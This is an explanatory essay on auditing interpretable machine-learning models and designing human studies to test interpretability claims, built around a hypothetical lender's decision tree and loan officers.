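These results are about computers, and a question that is easy for a computer can be very tedious for a person. A program can instantly check 512 endings that no one would want to read. The same is true of finding the most favourable applicant, counting approvals, and searching for the smallest change that flips a decision.

Software can also remove conditions that make no difference. In the lender's tree, one path leads to refusal for applicants with an income of at least 50, a debt of at least 60 and less than ten years in the job. An officer who reads this path to a customer would give all three as reasons. But applicants with lower incomes and the same debt are also refused, so the income condition is irrelevant, and the debt and short time in the job are enough for refusal.

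Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found such redundant conditions in almost all the decision trees they examined, including textbook examples and trees that algorithms had optimised to be small. They prove that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation it contains. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives an example tree in which up to 60% of the features on some paths are redundant.

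Izza and colleagues also provide algorithms that remove the redundancy in negligible time. These algorithms find a set of conditions from which none can be removed, but a completely different set might be smaller. The "hard" entry for trees in the table refers to finding the smallest set. A set with no superfluous conditions is probably good enough for an officer explaining a refusal.

Robot engineers have similar tools. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes software that checks a robot's simulated runs against rules written in signal temporal logic and scores how comfortably each run satisfies them. Researchers often test a robot from hundreds of starting positions and can't watch every recording, so they can use the scores to choose which to watch. The software checks only the simulated runs, not every run the robot's program allows.

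In all these cases, a person still has to say what counts as a fault. A program could have judged every set of rules in the capture-the-flag experiments, because winning has an exact definition. The 2024 team used winning as a stand-in for intentions people can't easily write down, such as driving considerately near cyclists. Similarly, a program can list everyone with a debt above 80 who gets a loan, but only after the manager thinks to ask about debt. A detector for unusual cases helps with faults nobody has thought of. It could flag a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms as rare without any rule about bathrooms, and a person would then decide whether the price makes sense.

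### Checks that need a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing the model's weights made participants worse at correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment, but the researchers had used those same weights to design the apartment. They saw that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they knew it would give an absurd price to an apartment with too many bathrooms. They reasonably point out that this fault would have been harder to find in a hidden model. However, they were looking for a weakness and had as much time as they liked, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

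An auditor can also test a model without seeing inside it, by feeding it cases and recording the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, and that one advantage of such testing is that the answers come from the system itself, so they are certain to match how it would behave in use.

An auditor who knows nothing about the form of the lender's model must test all 2,020 combinations of income and debt to rule out approvals for debts above 80. Adding time in the job, from 0 to 40 years, raises this to 82,820. The auditor could test a random sample instead. If the lender refused all 3,000 applicants in the sample, the auditor could be 95% confident that it approves fewer than about one in a thousand such applicants, but could not conclude that it approves none.

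Even with every weight hidden, testing the single most favourable applicant would be enough if the auditor knew that more income and more time in the job never count against anyone, and that more debt never counts in anyone's favour.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues more broadly for letting auditors see a system's internal workings, so that they can search for failures more effectively and interpret the system more thoroughly. Access to documentation and training data also helps them choose better tests. Much of this applies to large neural networks that nobody can follow step by step, so it supports giving auditors access whether or not a model is readable.

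There is less evidence that people find more faults when they have a readable model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that some of its curves were implausible. For example, it predicted higher demand in strong winds. The 42 participants studied the curves, made practice predictions and learned the true numbers. When later asked to pick the range of each feature where the model was most wrong, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Their own predictions were off by an average of 99 bicycles, while the model's were off by 121.

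This result is better than the housing results would suggest, but participants knew that the model had problems and had just seen it fail on half of the practice cases. They may also have relied on common sense about cycling in the wind rather than the curves. The study had no comparison group with a hidden model.

Experts have also used readable curves in real work. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of an additive model by hand. Physicians used it to align predictions of pneumonia and sepsis risk with their clinical knowledge, which they could not have done this way with a hidden model. However, they were members of the research team, so their success is weak evidence of how an ordinary hospital employee would do.

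A fair test would give two groups the same faulty model, show its workings to only one group, and ask both to look for faults. Kruschel and colleagues plan to include a model whose workings are hidden in their full study. Until such results exist, the lender is probably safest giving the weights to the manager who audits the policy, and warning the officers who handle single applications when a case is unusual.

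## How should a claim that a model is interpretable by construction be tested with people?

Designers who call a model interpretable by construction rarely check whether people can use it. Before running their capture-the-flag experiment, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented rules in temporal logic as interpretable to people. None had anyone other than the authors try to interpret the rules, and only three cited social-science research to support the claim.

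Tests with people are also rare across explainable AI. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they looked for evaluations only in those papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user test". Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11%.

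Many of these papers are about explanations added to a model afterwards. But Suh and colleagues also found papers that didn't test their method with people because it was supposedly explainable by design. Only a test can show whether people understand such a method.

Some of the tests researchers run are weak. Suh and colleagues found that some researchers only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no. Others compared the method with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors.

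### What can each kind of test establish?

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests into three levels and argue that the test should match the claim.

Functionally grounded tests involve no people. A researcher measures some property of the model, such as the number of leaves in a tree, as a stand-in for interpretability. This takes little effort, and it is reasonable if earlier experiments have shown that the property matters to people. A lender that cuts its tree from 16 leaves to 8 has shown only that the tree is smaller. Its loan officers may not find the tree much easier to follow, since Piltaver and colleagues found that the number of leaves mattered less than how far down the tree people had to read.

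Human-grounded tests use real people and a simplified task, such as predicting a model's answers under time pressure. The participants can be members of the public, so researchers can recruit many of them and vary one thing at a time. These tests can show that people generally find one format easier to follow than another, but not that the easier format will improve decisions at a particular lender.

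Application-grounded tests give experts the real task, or part of it, and measure a result that matters there, such as how many errors they find. These tests provide the strongest evidence, but only for that application. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how well people do when another person gives the explanation. At the lender, that explanation could be a page of guidance from an experienced officer. If new officers learn more from the page than from the model, calling the model interpretable means little.

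How well results at one level predict results at the next is an open problem.

### Predicting, describing and feeling confident

Researchers often score explanations by how accurately they reflect the model, which requires no people, and assume that a more accurate explanation gives people a better understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumed link between the levels.

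The 200 online participants saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into Class A and Class B. Each curve rose and fell at random, and the researchers had added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) covering 15% of its length. The random part had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so the added one was hard to spot. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that supposedly determined the AI's answer. For one group, the band was in the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place.

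Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 new curves, with the band visible but no feedback. The band showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that the AI's answers depended on peaks and valleys.

| Overlap with the right place | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
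|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would get 50% right. People with 70% or 55% overlap predicted significantly worse than people with full overlap. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from no drop to a drop of about 15 points. Going from 70% to 55% made little further difference, and the data ruled out a drop of 10 points or more.

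In the group that had accurate bands, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many others did little better than chance, a split that the averages don't show. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. So the less accurate bands mainly reduced the number of people who became good at predicting the AI.

The group with accurate bands is the most relevant to models that are interpretable by construction, because the explanation of such a model is accurate by definition. More than half of that group still got fewer than 16 right, so an accurate explanation isn't enough to make a model predictable. Officers with a printed decision tree would probably do better, because the tree states the whole rule, which the band did not.

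Many good predictors also couldn't say what the AI was doing. Of the 23 people in that group who got at least 16 right, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Conversely, in the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern got fewer than 16 predictions right. These comparisons were exploratory, and the descriptions are a rough measure because a pattern in a curve is hard to put into words and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

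People's ratings of their own understanding were even less reliable. In the 70% and 55% groups, where most people were close to guessing, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with accurate bands. This was one of five ratings of the explanations that Baer and colleagues asked for. With accurate bands, the ratings correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43, but in the other groups most of the correlations were close to zero. Even with accurate bands, the ratings correlated with accuracy mainly among people who predicted well, so they were almost useless for identifying who had failed to understand, though these subgroups were small.

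A test should separately measure how well people predict the model's decisions, how accurately they describe its rule, and how confident they are. An officer who predicts well but describes the rule wrongly may give customers false reasons for a refusal. Officers are also unlikely to ask for help if they feel confident despite predicting badly.

### A test for the lender

Suppose a vendor offers the lender a model and calls it interpretable by construction. The model is a weighted sum of income and debt that approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt. A real model would have more features, but two are enough to show how a test could work.

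1. Recruit the people who will do the job. Loan officers should do the tasks about single applications, and managers should do the ones about the whole policy.
2. Split them at random into two groups. Both study the same 20 past applications with the model's answers, but only one group also gets the printed model.
3. Replace "approve" and "refuse" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" everywhere, including on the printed model.
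4. Ask for predictions on new applications, with a confidence rating for each and no feedback. The group with the printed model has it on screen for half of these and works from memory for the rest.
5. Ask which change to one feature would flip the model's answer.
6. Ask everyone to write down the model's rule.
7. Bring back the real labels and ask people to review decisions, some of which contain planted faults.

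The group without the printed model shows how much people can work out from examples alone. If its members predict as well as the others, the printed model hasn't helped with prediction. Every group in Baer's experiment had some kind of band, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the less accurate bands misled people or gave them no useful information.

Neutral labels, which Rawshan and colleagues also used, stop officers from answering with their own opinion of who deserves a loan. The original labels have to be restored for the review of faults, because nobody can tell whether a decision labelled only "Type 2" is unacceptable.

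The lender should score answers about how to flip a decision against the model. For an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 75, either an income of 76 or a debt of 59 would be correct. The lender could score each officer's written rule by having someone else apply it to the test applications and counting how often the result matches the model's decision. It would then not have to judge whether a vague sentence counts as correct.

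The lender could plant a fault in a single decision by giving a debt score of 0 to an applicant whose file mentions a large loan. The model would then apply its rule correctly but approve someone it should refuse. To test managers, the lender could prepare several versions of the whole model, some sound and some with a fault such as a weight with the wrong sign. The lender needs both kinds because people tend to accept rules whether or not they are valid, and a manager who rejected everything would get a perfect score if every version were faulty.

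The number of participants limits how small a difference the test can detect. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. By the same calculation, a lender with 30 officers, 15 in each group, would have that chance only if the difference were about 16 points. If it found no significant difference, it couldn't conclude that the printed model was useless. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of 10 points would matter, then tested whether they could rule out a difference that large. The lender could do the same, though with so few officers the result might well be inconclusive.

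### Why not pick the test cases at random?

An officer who looks only at income can do well on random cases, since a cut-off at 50 agrees with this weighted sum on 75% of evenly spread applicants. That officer would get about 30 of 40 random applications right. An officer who considers both income and debt but makes a mistake on every fourth application would also get about 30 right, although only this second officer has understood that debt matters.

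To tell them apart, the lender needs applications on which the shortcut and the model disagree. A matching shortcut uses only debt, approving anyone with a debt below 50. The table shows four applicants on whom one shortcut or the other disagrees with the model, with income written first.

| Applicant | Model | Income only | Debt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 75) | refuse | approve | refuse |
| (40, 10) | approve | refuse | approve |
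| (80, 60) | approve | approve | refuse |
| (20, 40) | refuse | refuse | approve |

In all four cases, income and debt are both high or both low. When one is high and the other is low, the two shortcuts always match the model's output, so people's answers reveal very little.

If the lender uses ten applicants of each kind, an officer with either shortcut gets 20 out of 40, the same as guessing. An officer who approves only when income is high and debt is low also gets 20, because that rule refuses all 40. An officer who considers both features but errs a quarter of the time gets about 30.

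The test should also include many cases where the model is wrong, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends, so that officers can't score well just by predicting what they would decide themselves.

Scores on hand-picked cases don't show how often an officer would predict the model's decisions correctly at work. To measure that, the lender needs a separate random sample of its real applications. Hand-picked cases also test only for shortcuts the designer thought of. Talking to a few officers while they work through practice cases, as Rawshan and colleagues did with students before their main experiment, would probably reveal the common shortcuts.

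### Two officers with the same accuracy

Overall accuracy can also hide differences in how people review decisions. Suppose two officers, Ana and Ben, each review 40 of the model's decisions, 20 faulty and 20 sound.

| | Faulty decisions flagged | Sound decisions flagged | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 18 + 12 = 30 |
| Ben | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 12 + 18 = 30 |

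Ana and Ben are both right 75% of the time. But Ana's hit rate, the share of faulty decisions she flags, is 90%, and Ben's is 60%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of sound decisions she flags, is 40%, and his is 10%.

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell the two kinds of case apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas are

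sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(60%) is 0.25 and Z(90%) is 1.28. Rates below 50% give the matching negative numbers, so Z(40%) is −0.25. Ana's sensitivity is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, and Ben's is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. Ana's criterion is −0.51 and Ben's is +0.51. They are equally good at telling faulty decisions from sound ones, but Ana needs much less evidence before she flags a decision as faulty.

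The difference matters more at work, where faults are rarer. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 decisions are faulty and both officers keep the same rates. Ana catches 18 faults and wrongly flags 392 sound decisions, while Ben catches 12 and wrongly flags 98. Ana therefore raises 49 more false alarms for each additional fault she catches, which may be worthwhile if a faulty decision ruins someone and a second look takes two minutes. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them, since it would now be 61% for Ana, 89% for Ben and 98% for an officer who never flags anything.

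But Ana and Ben might not keep the same rates when faults are rare, because people who have just seen faults in half their cases are probably more alert than people who see one a week. The lender should therefore also run a longer session with few faults.

The way a screen presents a model's answer can change an overseer's criterion (how much evidence they need before saying yes) without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some had no help, some saw an AI's recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, while people who explored the evidence had a criterion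 close to that of people with no help. Greater knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity (their ability to distinguish sets with the theme from sets without it) but had no effect on their criterion.

Judging word puzzles differs from reviewing an AI's decisions, so the result doesn't show which way a loan officer's criterion would move. But it does suggest that the lender should run the test on the screen officers will use and report both error rates.

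### What happens when people fail the comprehension check?

Many online studies exclude people who fail questions about the instructions. This removes inattentive people but also changes whom the results describe. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people and kept 340. Of those kept, the people with the tree on screen got 78.7% of the mushrooms right. If the same share of people had failed in every group, and those who failed would have guessed, including them would have lowered that average to about 65%. The true figure is unknown, since some of them might have done better than guessing.

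The problem is worse if the check covers the model itself and comes after people have been assigned to a format. In a hypothetical study, 100 people get a tree and 100 get a list of weights. In the tree group, 90 pass the check and then predict 80% of cases correctly. In the weights group, only 50 pass, but they predict 85% correctly, so the weights look better. If everyone who failed would have guessed and been right half the time, the averages for the full groups are 77% for the tree and 67.5% for the weights. The check removed most of the people who found the weights confusing, although their confusion was part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

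A safer design is to check that people understand the task before assigning them to a format, as Baer and colleagues did, and then to keep everyone. If someone doesn't understand the printed model after that, the failure counts as a result.

Excluding people from the test makes sense for some claims. If the lender will let officers use the model only after they pass an exam, the test should include only officers who have passed it. The vendor could then claim that the model is interpretable to trained officers who pass the exam, and should report how many passed.

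### Are these the right people and the right tasks?

Online participants and most students aren't trained overseers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) identified 116 groups of participants, and only 9 were known to have knowledge of both medicine and AI. Most of the studies did not assess what participants knew about AI.

It is unclear which way this biases the results. Officers know more about lending and have more practice reading applications, so they may succeed where members of the public fail. But expertise doesn't prevent every mistake, and the people in Siu's experiment who knew formal logic well were highly confident even when they were wrong. A sensible compromise is to use online participants to eliminate formats that hardly anyone can follow, then test the remaining formats on a smaller number of officers.

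Even this kind of testing costs more than many organisations will want to spend. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and tests with people, which take a lot of resources because AI systems have overseers in many different settings. A checklist can confirm that an officer has a button for overriding the model, but not that the officer will press it at the right time.

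Artificial tasks raise a similar problem. Siu and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about how well people would check real robots, where training and stakes differ. Baer and colleagues defend their use of invented curves by arguing that being able to predict an AI in a controlled setting is a minimal requirement, and that explanations that fail there are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This argument is convincing when a designer claims that anyone can understand a model, but less so when the model is meant for experts, because the controlled setting deliberately removes the knowledge they would use to make sense of it.

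A more serious objection is that simulation may be the wrong goal. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance on human oversight (EDPS 2025) defines effective oversight by its results, such as preventing harm and making decisions fairer and better. An officer can meet that standard without being able to predict the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that researchers should test whether explanations help with particular tasks, such as debugging and auditing. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's two weights made people better at predicting its prices but worse at correcting its large mistakes.

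If the vendor claims that its model makes oversight safer, the test should be how many faults officers catch, however well they predict the model's decisions. Measuring prediction still helps explain a bad result. If officers miss most of the planted faults and also predict badly, they may need a clearer display or more training. If they predict almost perfectly but still miss most of the faults, they understand the model but aren't questioning it, and a clearer display could make that worse.

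### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried two kinds of substitute. One is a cognitive model such as CoXAM, which its developers fitted to the answers of the people it imitated. A lender could use such a model to choose which of several displays to test first, but not to show that loan officers understand the display, because the model already includes assumptions about how people read it.

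The other substitute is a language model that acts as a participant. *ConSim* (2025) used this method to compare many explanations, but states that simulated users do not replace studies with real people.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows how the method can go wrong. The researchers had language models predict how other AI models had classified texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a simulated participant that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or any of the classifier's earlier answers. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both to classify. Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly.

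The researchers then hid the names of the classes so that the language models would have to rely on the explanations. But the highest-scoring explanation only revealed the hidden class's name and contained no information about how the classifier worked. Once a language model knew that "Class 0" meant "surgeon", it could again judge the biography itself. The lender's test would have the same weakness if the printed model called Type 1 applicants "safe borrowers".

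The results also depended on which language model stood in for the human participant. Three of the four models did slightly better with explanations, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse. All four were fairly small, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. But a stronger model could be an even worse substitute for a loan officer, because it would probably apply a printed decision tree without mistakes and so wouldn't show where a tired person would take the wrong branch.

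Simulated participants are more useful for finding problems in the test itself. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns an experiment's published description into a program and runs it with language models as participants. Twelve social scientists each tried it on a study they knew well, and together they reviewed 98 places where the tool had flagged information as missing, unclear or contradictory. The scientists thought it would help with designing studies, but stressed that simulated results can't replace evidence about people. With a tool like this, the lender could discover that it had left the word "approve" on one page of the printed model, and fix it before taking any officers away from their work.
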